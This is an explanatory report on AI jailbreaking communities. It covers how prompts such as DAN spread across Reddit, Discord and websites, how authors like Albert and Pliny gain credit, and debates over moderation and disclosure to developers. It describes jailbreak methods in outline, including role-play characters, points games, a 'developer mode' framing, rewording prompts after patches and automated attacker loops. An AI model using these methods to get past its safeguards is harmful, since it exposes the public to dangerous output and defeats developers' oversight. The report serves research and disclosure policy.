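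He set up the website Jailbreak Chat in early 2023 to collect jailbreak prompts in one place. He scraped prompts from Reddit and other forums, added his own, and gave each one a link and a copy button. Visitors could submit jailbreaks, try other people's, and vote them up or down according to how well they worked (Metz, 2023, *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*). The prompts with the most votes appeared at the top, which gave their authors some recognition.

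Albert added his own "jailbreak score." He ran each prompt with about 50 forbidden questions, from a request for a swear word to much more dangerous ones, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the answers were offensive. This was more consistent than voting, since visitors could test the prompts with any questions they liked. But he tested the prompts only on GPT-3.5, so the scores were of little use for judging how well they worked on the newer and more resistant GPT-4.

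Albert thought the main benefit was a shorter feedback loop, because everyone could see what was working and start from there. One of his own best-known jailbreaks combined a technique from a research paper he had seen on Twitter with a prompt a student had written for Microsoft's Bing chatbot. He said OpenAI was also reading the site and using some of the ideas there to train its models. He thought OpenAI had been fixing the original ChatGPT about every two weeks, though the fixes never stopped every jailbreak.

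Archived votes from Jailbreak Chat show that different prompts came to dominate as 2023 went on. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) follows 76 jailbreaks through 188 archived snapshots of the site from February to December 2023. To estimate which prompts people were using, the researchers assumed that novices choose the prompts with the most votes and experienced users choose those gaining votes fastest. This is plausible, but nobody recorded which prompts visitors copied. The site stopped adding prompts after May 2023, a few months after it opened.

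### A year of prompts

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the fullest study of how jailbreaks spread, covers December 2022 to December 2023. It identified 1,405 jailbreaks among 15,140 prompts collected from 14 sources.

The researchers went through nearly 169,000 Reddit posts. They took posts that users had labelled as jailbreaks from two general subreddits, and treated everything on r/ChatGPTJailbreak as a possible jailbreak. For Discord, they searched a public directory for "ChatGPT", inspected the 20 largest servers in the results and kept the six that had channels for collecting prompts. The websites they used were Jailbreak Chat, FlowGPT and AIPRM, a browser add-on with its own library of prompts.

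| Source | Prompts of all kinds | Jailbreaks | Accounts sharing jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three subreddits | 1,055 | 425 | 351 |
| Six Discord servers | 1,106 | 469 | 210 |
| Three websites | 12,763 | 509 | 277, without Jailbreak Chat |
| Two existing datasets | 216 | 2 | Not given |

In total, 803 different accounts shared a jailbreak. The counts in the table add up to more than that because some accounts posted in more than one place. Of the 803, 632 (79 per cent) shared only one jailbreak. Shen and colleagues conclude that most jailbreak authors were amateurs, which fits what other studies found about community members.

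The 1,405 prompts may not all be general-purpose jailbreaks. Three people checked a sample of 400 for Shen and colleagues and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks. But Piet and colleagues, working with a larger set from the same project, accepted only about a third of its 2,674 entries as universal jailbreaks, meaning prompts to which a user could attach any forbidden request. They discarded 1,036 entries from FlowGPT, many of them long role-play stories designed to produce explicit content. Such a story may well be a jailbreak, but it is of little use to somebody who wants anything else.

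### The "131 jailbreak communities"

The "131 jailbreak communities" that Shen and colleagues identified are clusters of prompts with similar wording. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) repeats the figure as 131 communities "over platforms such as Reddit and Discord", which sounds like 131 groups of people. The table lists only nine groups of people: three subreddits and six Discord servers.

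"Community" here is a term from network analysis for a set of points, in this case prompts, with many links to one another and few to the rest. The researchers compared every pair of jailbreaks by Levenshtein distance, the number of single characters someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. They converted this into a similarity score and linked two prompts if the score was above 0.5. They then used a standard procedure called the Louvain algorithm to sort the prompts into communities.

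One person could have written all the prompts in a cluster, or prompts in several clusters. The number 131 also depends on the clustering threshold, since a stricter one would have split some clusters.

About nine in ten clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts posted the prompts in each of these clusters, in two places over 42 days. The 11 largest clusters averaged 24 accounts, seven places and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people pass on a jailbreak, and write variants of it, once they know it works. People also copy a prompt because everybody is talking about it, which could have the same effect. The difference in lifespan is also partly arithmetic, because the more prompts a cluster has, the further apart its earliest and latest are likely to be.

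### Following DAN from place to place

The most widely spread cluster, which the researchers named "Basic", contains DAN and its close variants. These are its main dates, with two from outside the study:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2022 | Walker posts the first DAN on r/ChatGPT |
| 8 January 2023 | The study's earliest "Basic" prompt appears on r/ChatGPTPromptGenius |
| 4 February 2023 | SessionGloomy posts DAN 5.0 |
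| 9 February 2023 | Variants begin to appear on other subreddits or Discord |
| 11 October 2023 | The study's last "Basic" prompt appears |

DAN started on r/ChatGPT, 24 days before the study's earliest example, which came from a different subreddit. The study missed this because its jailbreaks from r/ChatGPT begin only in February 2023, as do those from r/ChatGPTJailbreak and from the Discord server that supplied the most. Some of the month that DAN apparently took to spread beyond its first subreddit therefore reflects when the data begin. It is safer to conclude that variants were appearing in several places within days of DAN 5.0.

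The variants kept the idea but changed the details. The most typical prompt in the cluster has a points game like the one in DAN 5.0, but the character starts with 10 points instead of 35, loses five for each refusal and earns five for each answer. Other people only renamed the character. *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which tested jailbreaks collected online, notes that many DAN-type prompts differed only in the character's name and worked about equally well.

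Rewording could matter more after a patch. Shen and colleagues found that most of the jailbreaks they tested almost stopped working on the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2023. The most effective ones still succeeded 48 per cent of the time, and changing a tenth of their words raised this to 86 per cent. People therefore had a good reason to post slightly altered copies, which a search for similar wording will group together.

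Thirty-nine accounts had contributed to "Basic" by the time it ended. The researchers think OpenAI's patches may have stopped it, though users may also have moved on. A cluster they called "Advanced" had appeared on 8 February. Its prompts were about twice as long and told ChatGPT that it was in a special developer mode. They continued to circulate until November.

### From Discord to the open web

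In the clusters that Shen and colleagues traced, jailbreaks reached the websites an average of 23 days after first appearing on Reddit or Discord. The true delay may have been longer, since the study missed early posts on r/ChatGPT. Some delay makes sense if the people who filled the websites were collecting jailbreaks from forums, as Albert did.

Clusters that began on Discord took longer to spread. The slowest example, "Anarchy", first appeared there on 3 April 2023 and took 109 days to reach a website and 142 to reach Reddit. The delay may have been deliberate, because Shen and colleagues found Discord comments asking others not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. But this is one cluster, and the comments don't show that these requests slowed the spread. Outsiders may not have known about the prompts, or may not have wanted them.

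The main source of jailbreaks seemed to change in the autumn of 2023. Until August, Reddit and Discord had supplied at least 62 per cent of each month's jailbreaks, but from September the websites supplied more than 75 per cent. Shen and colleagues explain that people had begun to package jailbreaks with models and offer them as a service, and used forums more for promotion.

This growth came from a single website, FlowGPT, since Jailbreak Chat and AIPRM had stopped supplying prompts by the end of June. Two of the 11 largest clusters appeared only on FlowGPT, and one of them consisted of prompts that made the model answer in the form of a story. Piet and colleagues found a lot of explicit role-play on the site, so part of the shift may have been a change in what people were sharing, and the jailbreakers of Reddit and Discord had not necessarily moved to it.

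### The few who kept going

Most accounts posted a single jailbreak, but 28 kept producing and refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days. These 28 made up 3.5 per cent of the accounts and shared nearly a fifth of the collection, roughly 250 jailbreaks, or nine each on average.

The busiest account belonged to a Discord user who posted 36 jailbreaks on three servers between February and October 2023. The user discussed strategy with others and quickly adapted prompts written for GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard. People like this probably do much of the work of spreading jailbreaks between groups and keeping them up to date. On one server, Spreadsheet Warriors, just three accounts had posted all 61 jailbreaks the researchers found.

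The study counts accounts rather than people, so someone who used different names on Reddit and Discord would look like two people, and their jailbreaks would seem to have spread from one person to another. The study may therefore have missed some long-term members.

### Do experienced people copy or invent?

Yu and colleagues watched people come up with jailbreaks, a process that a collection of finished prompts doesn't show. They asked 92 participants to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. They recruited the participants through social media and word of mouth, and most were aged 18 to 25. Half had rated their knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 5 out of 10, and the other half from 6 to 10. Participants worked alone, could try as often as they liked and received a $15 gift card. The researchers showed them no examples, so anything they imitated was something they already knew.

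Of the 46 participants in the more experienced half, 41 (89 per cent) imitated existing jailbreaks. The paper gives 95.3 per cent, which would be right for a group of 43. The 41 reused familiar phrases and the names of well-known characters, including DAN, and they generally got more detailed answers than the novices.

Most novices (39 of 46) first asked for the fake story directly, which never worked. Many then came up with role play or an innocent-sounding excuse on their own. The novices' prompts were more varied than those of the experienced group. Some claimed that the story would protect somebody, an approach the researchers had not seen in the 448 jailbreaks they had collected online. Everyone who tried this got at least one detailed answer.

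This suggests that communities are good at passing on what works, but that knowing it may narrow what their members try. The evidence is indirect, because the experienced participants rated their own experience and may never have belonged to a community. The novices' results are also a reason for caution in tracing jailbreaks from one place to another. Two people can think of the same strategy independently, so a shared strategy is weak evidence of copying. Shen and colleagues' clusters are better evidence because they are based on similar wording.

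Half the participants could ask ChatGPT for help writing their prompts, but as a group they did not outperform the others by a statistically significant margin. One of them, however, passed messages back and forth between two copies of the chatbot so that one could improve its attack on the other. The researchers then built a similar program, which turned 729 of 766 failed prompts into prompts that worked.

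### What has changed by 2026

Reddit has banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, the biggest public space for displaying jailbreaks, and PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that X would ban jailbreaking in its terms of service from 15 January 2026. Sharing has probably moved further towards Discord and private chats, where researchers see less of it, so a study that repeated Shen and colleagues' method today would miss more than theirs did.

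A general collection of jailbreaks also seems less useful than it was. Albert planned to give each model its own section on Jailbreak Chat, but dropped the idea because the same prompts worked on all of them with slight changes. *PrompTrend* got a different result in 2025, when it rewrote each of its 198 prompts in 71 ways and tried them on nine commercial models. Only 2 per cent of attempts succeeded, and only about one in six of the rewriting methods worked even modestly well on models from more than one company. The automatic rewriting must have ruined some good prompts, so the 2 per cent is not a fair measure of what the people who wrote them could do. But if a jailbreak works on only one company's models, people need a place to test it against the current version more than they need a library.

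Developers can now respond faster, too. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, but a separate filter that checks incoming prompts is much easier to update. Piet and colleagues trained one on a month of jailbreaks from 2023. Without retraining, its miss rate rose from 0.2 per cent of attacks to 5.5 per cent over the next nine months. When they retrained it every week on its own classifications, it missed about 0.3 per cent across the whole period. This worked because public jailbreaks changed slowly. The experiment used old data and does not show how often companies update their filters.

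Creo and colleagues also found little change in what users wrote, but their study is limited evidence about jailbreak forums. Their "jailbreaking communities" were participants in events at the hacking conference DEF CON and people who had posted chats on the site ShareGPT. The trend over time comes from WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. A small, skilled group on a private Discord server could have been improving steadily without affecting these results.

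The biggest change is that software, not just people, now finds jailbreaks. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast episode from September 2026, covers AI attackers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from repeated trial and reward. It also describes jailbreaks that testers found on small, freely downloadable models and then got to work on leading commercial ones. Jailbreaks like these may never appear on a forum.

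Other programs collect what people post. One package on PyPI (2026), a public library of Python software, is advertised as gathering new jailbreaks from more than 15 places on the open web and trying them on the user's own model. A hobbyist's prompt could therefore end up in a company's safety tests without anyone sending it there.

The packaging of jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues noticed in 2023 has also continued, in services such as Kriminal.ai, which Todd described. Customers of these services don't get a prompt they could copy or improve.

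Nobody seems to have measured how many of the jailbreaks now in circulation were generated by software. A prompt's wording may not show whether a person or a program wrote it, because a program can start from a jailbreak that a person wrote, and people can post a program's output as their own.

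## How do authors get credit, and what does status bring them?

Anyone can copy a jailbreak and post it as their own, so authors depend on others to say whose work it is. The early jailbreakers seem to have been good about crediting each other, at least among people they knew. Authors also protect their credit by naming and signing their prompts and announcing them before anyone else can. For a few people, the resulting reputation has led to paid work, even though the prompts that earned it seldom stay effective for long.

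### Who says whose idea it was

Inie and colleagues found their interviewees extremely respectful of one another's work. One man had published a blog post full of jailbreaks and was anxious that the researchers might think he had invented them. He said most came from other people and he had only collected and analysed them. He thought readers could tell who had made each one because the author's icon or initials were visible.

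A screenshot of a jailbreak can show its author's name or picture. Text is much easier to reuse, but the name is lost when somebody pastes the prompt into another forum. The move from screenshots to collections of copyable text therefore made jailbreaks more useful but their authors easier to forget.

Other interviewees gave credit in passing. One doubted that prompt injection would last because the classic kind didn't seem to work on Anthropic's model, and credited Riley Goodside, another participant, with noticing this. The man who described the attack on a website for children's stories made it clear that he had only explained the method and that others had carried it out. This was fair to them, but it also distanced him from the beheadings.

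People in such a small scene probably found it easy to be scrupulous about credit, because they knew each other's work and would notice if someone took it. The norm could easily be weaker on a subreddit with 200,000 users, most of whom have no idea where a prompt first appeared. Anyone who did pass off other people's prompts as their own also probably wouldn't have told an interviewer.

Between 7 and 13 of the 28 interviewees valued social credit, either for adding something useful to the discussion or for getting a response on social media. The paper identifies speakers only by number, and sometimes not even that way, but it names 26 of the 28 in its acknowledgements. A post can get a large response without being useful, since a joke that 100,000 people see may teach them nothing about the model. The blog post was useful, although little in it was original.

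Some interviewees also expected recognition to depend on which risks were in fashion. One described people squabbling over whether to worry about "murder bots" or "racist bots", which he found silly because nobody knew how to fix either.

### Names, numbers and signatures

Users could see from the numbers on the DAN prompts that each version descended from earlier ones, but not who had written those. The numbering in effect made DAN common property. Anyone could post the next version, and the character became better known than any of its authors. When the experienced participants in the study by Yu and others borrowed DAN's name, they were at most acknowledging a tradition, and certainly not Walker.

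Alex Albert, who ran Jailbreak Chat, gave his prompts names such as Ucar and AIM. A short name lets people discuss or vote on a long prompt without pasting it in full. It also makes an adaptation easier to recognise, though only for people who know the original.

Albert's most successful announcement shows how credit can shift even when an author is careful. On 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, he tweeted what he called the first jailbreak to get around its filters every time. He credited the idea to a user called vaibhavk97 and said he had "just generalized it" to work on ChatGPT. In the following week's issue of his newsletter, *Report #5*, Albert (2023) reported that the tweet had drawn more than 1.4 million views and reached fourth place on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The newsletter had gained 1,304 subscribers in a week, many of them through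 a second tweet, about Ucar and AIM, which also led to an article in Vice.

Albert's newsletter credited Vaibhav as someone "who helped me create" the jailbreak, a smaller role than the tweet had given him. Albert also offered readers who recruited ten subscribers a T-shirt for the "token smugglers association", named after the technique. He didn't plagiarize, since he had named his source in the original announcement and had done work to adapt the idea. But most of the new attention went to him because he had the website and the newsletter.

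Pliny the Liberator built a signature into the jailbreak he wrote for OpenAI's GPT-4o in May 2024. The prompt told the chatbot to print a dividing line in its answers whose letters spelled "love Pliny", so anyone who used it and posted a screenshot credited him, even without mentioning him. Users could delete the signature, but VentureBeat described the prompt as full of seemingly arbitrary symbols, and someone who can't tell which ones matter has good reason to leave them all in.

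### The race after a release

OpenAI presented GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time, and Pliny posted his jailbreak at 2:29 that afternoon. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier on Security, June 2026) noted that somebody had taken only days to get around the restrictions meant to stop Claude Fable 5 from being used for cyberattacks. A reader credited Pliny in the comments.

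Being first to jailbreak a new model brings credit that a copier can't easily take, because a public post is dated. It also helps jailbreakers reach reporters while they are still writing about the model. But it is weaker evidence of skill, because a practised jailbreaker can start from prompts that worked on the previous model, and the first prompt to work may not unlock much. VentureBeat's examples for GPT-4o were explicit song lyrics and an attempt to diagnose an uploaded X-ray, neither of which is among the outputs safeguards most need to prevent.

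Status on a Discord server can be more local. Administrators can give members roles, which appear beside their names and may open private channels, so a newcomer can see who runs the server. Pliny and his friends probably learned more about one another from the contests they held when BASI was small, because if one member extracts the instructions another has hidden in a custom chatbot, both know who won.

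### Does it really work?

A screenshot shows at most that a prompt worked once, since a user can keep regenerating the answer until the prompt works. One person interviewed by Inie and colleagues described people who generated a hundred answers, got twelve toxic ones and called the model 12 per cent toxic. If someone posted only one of those twelve, readers wouldn't know about the 88 that weren't toxic.

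Other people usually check whether a prompt works by trying it, and the votes on Jailbreak Chat recorded the results. But a prompt that collected hundreds of votes before a patch may still look good afterward, even if it no longer works.

People can also disagree about what counts as working. Pliny told VentureBeat that, as far as he knew, none of his jailbreaks had ever been fully patched. When somebody reported that one was dead, he would test it and need only "a few retries or a couple of word changes" to get it working. Yet in the same article, VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had patched his GPT-4o prompt. Both could be true, because a prompt doesn't work for a user who gives up after a refusal, while its author knows what to change. On r/ChatGPT in early 2023, someone might have posted the changed version under a new number.

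An attack meant to reveal a secret is easier to check. Some of Inie and colleagues' interviewees wrote the model's hidden instructions themselves, so they could compare the model's output with the original text. This works only on a model the tester has set up, and it doesn't show whether the same attack would succeed against a company's own chatbot.

Success is hardest to check when a jailbreak produces dangerous instructions. Metz warned that jailbreaks may produce "simply falsehoods", and a chatbot that agrees to explain how to make a weapon may explain it wrongly. Few people on a forum could spot the errors, and nobody there could safely or legally test the instructions. When members say that a jailbreak works, they usually mean only that the chatbot stopped refusing, so an author can overstate a success without lying.

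### Hype, copying and resale

Pliny has attracted at least one critic because of his fame. 0dev's *Reddit Post Criticizes Prominent AI Jailbreaker 'Pliny the Liberator' for Overhyped Exploits* summarises a complaint by a cybersecurity professional, who called Pliny's jailbreaks "slop" built on basic, outdated tricks. The critic also feared that sensational jailbreaks would frighten the public and lead to rules that hurt open models. This is one person's opinion, reported second-hand, and it doesn't show what other jailbreakers think.

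As summarized, the critic objects that the jailbreaks are too simple to deserve so much admiration, but doesn't say they fail. A security professional may give credit only for finding a new kind of weakness, while a hobbyist may admire any prompt that gets past a company with far more money and staff. By the professional's stricter standard, most of the DAN series would also deserve little credit.

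Albert wrote that he shared his jailbreaks so that others would build on them, and that a thousand people writing jailbreaks would find many more new methods than "10 AI researchers stuck in a lab". He also thought jailbreaks were flashy enough to interest people who would never read a technical discussion of AI. An author with these aims loses little when a prompt spreads without his name.

But his site also depended on other people's work, and he thought users should link to the site instead of pasting long prompts into a thread. Linking gave a prompt a chance to win votes, but it also drew readers from the author's thread to his collection. The blogger who refused credit for his examples had faced the same problem on a smaller scale and dealt with it by leaving the authors visible.

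Companies can use a jailbreak without crediting its author, whether they are start-ups borrowing from BASI's server or paid services such as Kriminal.ai. The paid services never show customers the prompt, so customers don't see any signature in it. An author would find it hard to discover that such a service was selling a jailbreak he had given away and, if he had posted it under an invented name, to prove that it was his.

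### From jailbreaks to jobs

Albert's career is the clearest example of status leading to a job. In March 2023, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, shared one of Albert's posts about GPT-4 on Twitter and wrote approvingly of "democratized red teaming". Three and a half months later, on 30 June, Albert (2023) announced in *Anthropic's first prompt engineer* that he had graduated, moved to another state and started work at Anthropic as a resident prompt engineer.

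He has risen within the company. When The Cognitive Revolution interviewed him about Claude 3 in *Claude Interpreter*, he was leading the company's relations with outside developers, and the host still remembered him for Jailbreak Chat. By May 2026, he was a research product manager working on the next Claude model, according to Behind the Craft's *Inside How Anthropic Is Building the Next Claude* (2026).

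Albert did not say in his announcement that jailbreaking got him the job. He had a relevant degree, had built applications with GPT-3 before ChatGPT existed, and wrote a newsletter with several thousand followers. Still, people knew him for the website and the newsletter, and Inie and colleagues write that developers were then in "urgent need" of red teamers and professional prompt engineers. One of their interviewees already had the job title "staff prompt engineer".

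Pliny has stayed independent. In 2024 he told VentureBeat that he lived on contract work, including some red teaming, and that AI companies had contacted him and been "quite impressed". TIME magazine put him on its 2025 list of influential people in AI. He is famous under a pseudonym, which must make applying for ordinary jobs awkward, but he can evidently do contract work without giving it up.

Other jailbreakers have found paid work closer to their hobby. Valen Tagliabue is reportedly paid to test models, and David McCarthy reportedly teaches classes for security staff. Companies also pay bounties, which jailbreakers can earn without being famous.

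These people succeeded, so their cases are little evidence of anyone else's chances. Most of the accounts in the collection by Shen and others shared only one jailbreak, which is hardly enough to build a reputation. The interviewee who hoped to be hired for jailbreaking had dropped out of community college. Jailbreaking gave him a way to show his skills without a degree, but the study did not follow him to see whether an employer noticed.

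Recognition also had a downside for Albert. He told The Cognitive Revolution in the spring of 2023 that he had started for fun, but felt he had "lost sight" of this as jailbreaking became more popular and stressful and he had to think about the ethics of what he shared.

### Hackers, free software and pirates

Jenna Burrell, director of research at the non-profit Data & Society, told Metz that Albert and others like him belonged to a long Silicon Valley tradition of breaking new tools. She traced it to the phone phreaks, who from the 1950s onward worked out how to manipulate the telephone system. The comparison fits jailbreakers' curiosity and play, but comparing them with people who gave away software better explains how they get credit.

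| Group | What they give away | Where the author's name appears | How long it is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-software authors | A program and its code | In the credits and the record of changes | For years, if somebody maintains it |
| Software pirates | A copy with its protection removed | In a text file packed with the copy | Often as long as the original |
| Phone jailbreakers | A tool for unlocking a phone | On the tool, often as a team name | Until an update closes the hole |
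| AI jailbreakers | A prompt | In a post, or in the prompt itself | Until a patch or a new model |

In *Homesteading the Noosphere* (1998), the programmer Eric Raymond described his own community as a gift culture, in which people gain status through what they give away. One of its strongest taboos was removing someone's name from a project's credits without permission. Albert's tweet and the blogger's disclaimer follow much the same rule. But a software project usually lists its contributors in a fixed place, while a prompt has no such record unless someone chooses to write one.

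In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole argued that programmers also give work away to show their ability to future employers. They expected this motive to be stronger when the right people can see the work, when effort affects the result, and when the result reveals talent. The right people could see jailbreaks, since OpenAI's president was sharing them. But a jailbreak is less reliable evidence of talent, because novices sometimes succeed and a screenshot may record one lucky answer. An employer would learn more from a long series of jailbreaks, or from a site like Albert's, than from a single viral prompt.

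Pirates resemble Pliny more than Albert in how they sought credit. Martin Paul Eve's *Warez* (2021) describes closed groups that competed for prestige by being the first to release a pirated copy, and that put their group's name in a file distributed with it. But the pirates mostly gave away other people's work, and a copied game, unlike a jailbreak, doesn't stop working because too many people have it.

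Inie and colleagues think many of the jailbreak techniques they recorded stopped working partly because the community was so open, which made it easier for developers to fix the vulnerabilities. Free software, by contrast, tends to improve as more people use it and report faults. A jailbreak's author gains status by showing it to as many people as possible, but this also exposes it to the company that will patch it.

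Phone jailbreakers had the same problem, but some of their reputations outlasted their tools. David Wang helped bring iPhone jailbreaking to Windows computers in 2007, later won a Pwnie Award, a prize given by security specialists, for work with a jailbreaking team, and then worked for a security company. His skills remained valuable after Apple had fixed the security flaws. The same could be true of a good AI jailbreaker, because Inie and colleagues found that specific techniques go out of date sooner than the broader strategies behind them. But a prompt that anyone can write in English is weaker proof of skill than a phone exploit, so an AI jailbreaker probably has to keep producing new jailbreaks to convince others of their skill.

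## What do the communities forbid, and when do members hold a jailbreak back?

Limited evidence suggests that moderators of jailbreaking communities remove few prompts for being dangerous. Whoever finds a jailbreak usually decides whether to hold it back. Some people publish at once, some tell the developer first, and some share the prompt only with friends. Pliny the Liberator became known by publishing jailbreaks, but in July 2026 he said he was withholding one for political reasons.

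### Whom the rules protect

Rules are usually listed beside the posts on subreddits and in a channel that newcomers see first on Discord servers. Nobody seems to have compared the rules of the main jailbreaking groups, and those of the largest, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, disappeared from view when Reddit banned it in December 2025. It is therefore hard to say how the groups differ, but we can still work out whose interests a given rule would serve.

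A ban on selling prompts would mostly benefit members, who can get prompts free if no one sells them. A rule against low-effort requests, such as posts that only ask for something that works today, would also mostly benefit members, because regulars get tired of answering them. A strict version of that rule would hurt newcomers, who are the most likely to ask. Neither rule matters much to anyone outside the group.

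A ban on sexual content involving minors protects children, but it also protects the forum, which would soon lose its host if it allowed such content. Bans on sexual images of real people and on instructions for violence also protect both potential victims and the forum, so a rule's wording seldom reveals why moderators adopted it. A better test is whether they keep the rule when they no longer risk losing their host. PiunikaWeb reported that after Reddit's ban, some members were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, which no single company controls. If moderators there still forbid members from sharing ways to make sexual images of a classmate, their motive is presumably to protect the classmate.

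Discord's *Community Guidelines* (2025) apply to every user, and to whole servers as well as individual messages, whatever rules a server has of its own. For servers open to everyone, Discord describes a wide audience as a privilege that brings extra responsibility. It expects their moderators to deal with reported problems and know when to pass one on to the company's safety staff. A small invitation-only server has to obey the general guidelines too, but it is less likely to contain anyone who would complain. The groups that outsiders can't see may therefore face the least pressure to moderate.

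Some of the minors who need protection are members. Inverse interviewed a 16-year-old in India who was a regular on r/ChatGPT and had written successful jailbreaks. A forum that trades prompts for erotica can ban sexual content about minors and still supply erotica to minors unless it also checks ages, which volunteer moderators can hardly do.

Jailbreakers also have a reason to post the content that such rules would forbid, because it is the most striking proof that a prompt works. Spiritual Spell did this when he announced his Claude jailbreak, and Pliny's announcement of a jailbreak in August 2025 listed a nerve agent. A group could require jailbreakers to black out the dangerous parts, and readers would still see that the model had answered.

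### What a moderator can see

David McCarthy said in April 2026 that he had never seen a prompt on his Discord server threatening enough to remove. He also admitted that members might do harm with what they learned there.

Both statements could be true, because a general-purpose jailbreak often contains nothing threatening. Any harm comes from what somebody later asks for, in a conversation that no moderator sees. A moderator who judges prompts by their wording would therefore let through most general-purpose jailbreaks, although they could do the most damage. Judging a prompt by what it can unlock would be more sensible, but the moderator would have to test it on dangerous requests, which would break the AI companies' rules.

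McCarthy's statement is still weak evidence that his server is harmless. One person can't read everything thousands of members post, and he decides for himself what counts as "threatening enough". Since he distrusts the companies' judgement about what an AI may say, his standard is probably more permissive than theirs.

*PrompTrend* argues that Discord's light moderation helps members improve their attacks faster. It adds that Discord's bug bounty page allows several days for assessing a report, which gives attackers more time. But that page presumably covers security flaws in Discord's own software, so it is poor evidence of how quickly the company or a volunteer would deal with a dangerous prompt.

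The Jailbreak Chat votes that Fortune described measured how well a prompt worked, so a prompt could rise to the top by being good at unlocking dangerous answers. The votes did not measure whether sharing a prompt was wise, which left ethical judgments about posting to Alex Albert, who ran the site.

### Keeping quiet for different reasons

Responsible disclosure means telling the developer about a weakness and leaving time to fix it before publishing it. It is an established practice in computer security, where researchers traditionally waited a few months.

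Many hobbyists have little reason to report a jailbreak to the developer. Someone who uses one to write erotica would risk losing it. Early users of r/ChatGPT had the same worry, Garbage Day reported, and it led some people on Discord to ask others not to post prompts publicly. Hiding a jailbreak from the developer to keep it working is almost the opposite of responsible disclosure, although outsiders see only silence in both cases.

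### The case for publishing

A public jailbreak lets other people check what a company has claimed about its model. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it reported that on standard tests they resisted jailbreaks about as well as its o4-mini. Pliny almost immediately announced on X that he had jailbroken them. According to Dataconomy (2025), OpenAI was offering $500,000 in a challenge to find and report new risks in the models, but Pliny went public instead of submitting his findings privately.

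His success doesn't show that OpenAI's test results were wrong, since o4-mini might have failed against him too. But people who read only the results could easily have thought the models were safer than they were. Some of the early jailbreakers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed published their jailbreaks for this reason.

Waiting would also have achieved little with gpt-oss, because anyone could download the models and OpenAI had no way to patch the copies on other people's computers. The case for telling the developer first is much stronger with ChatGPT and Claude, which run on the companies' own machines. Holding a jailbreak back for a few weeks may let the developer protect everyone at once.

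Some people publish jailbreaks because reporting them has failed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, warn that dissatisfied finders may go public to get attention, retaliate or force a quick fix. Both have first-hand experience of the problem. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, has tried to report jailbreaks himself, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the leading developers before release.

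### The case against

A public prompt also helps people who could not have written it themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram was training its members in jailbreaking so that they could troubleshoot weapons, design explosives and plan attacks. They do not claim that these members used prompts from hobbyist forums, but copying a working prompt takes less training than inventing one.

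In the summer of 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which treats publication as part of the danger. It adds up scores for four things:

| Factor | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The model takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | The same technique works for more kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Attackers need less effort and skill to turn it into a real attack |
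| Discoverability | Attackers can get hold of the technique more easily |

A public jailbreak gets the full score for discoverability, while one that a trusted person keeps confidential gets zero. A finder can therefore raise a prompt's severity by posting it on X. The total score gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic can raise the level if it thinks the formula underestimates the risk, but can't lower it.

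The scale also supports part of the jailbreakers' argument. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools is rated level 0, no matter how many people have read it. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would now be level 0, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. Pliny makes a similar argument about open models.

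By this reasoning, people could safely publish much of what hobbyists find. But an author who has tested a prompt on only one kind of request may not know what else it unlocks.

It is also unclear how much difference withholding one prompt makes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. An attacker denied one of these jailbreaks could have found another. But the techniques were available to combine only because people had published them.

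### Why it is hard to tell the companies

People who find a jailbreak and want to report it to the developer often have no clear way to do so. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks in August 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws or had no such programme.

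| Route | Who can use it | What it covers | What the finder gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties | Accepted applicants | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A possible reward, in return for secrecy |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Anyone | Cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | No payment, but freedom to publish at an agreed time |
| Google's feedback buttons | Any user | Individual answers | No acknowledgement |
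| SpaceXAI's safety address | Anyone | Problems with its models | An automated reply, in Barton-Cooper's case |

Barton-Cooper wrote to the last of these in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak but never heard back from a person. He had included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, among them redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon.

Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong answer to jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Piet and colleagues kept a filter up to date by retraining it weekly, which suggests that quick repairs are at least possible. Google's buttons for flagging bad answers would help little even with a slow repair, because they give users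 no place to explain the method that produced the answer.

Gleave's organisation knows people at many of the companies, and they listen to it. But they dispute how serious its findings are, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards and never guarantee that they will act.

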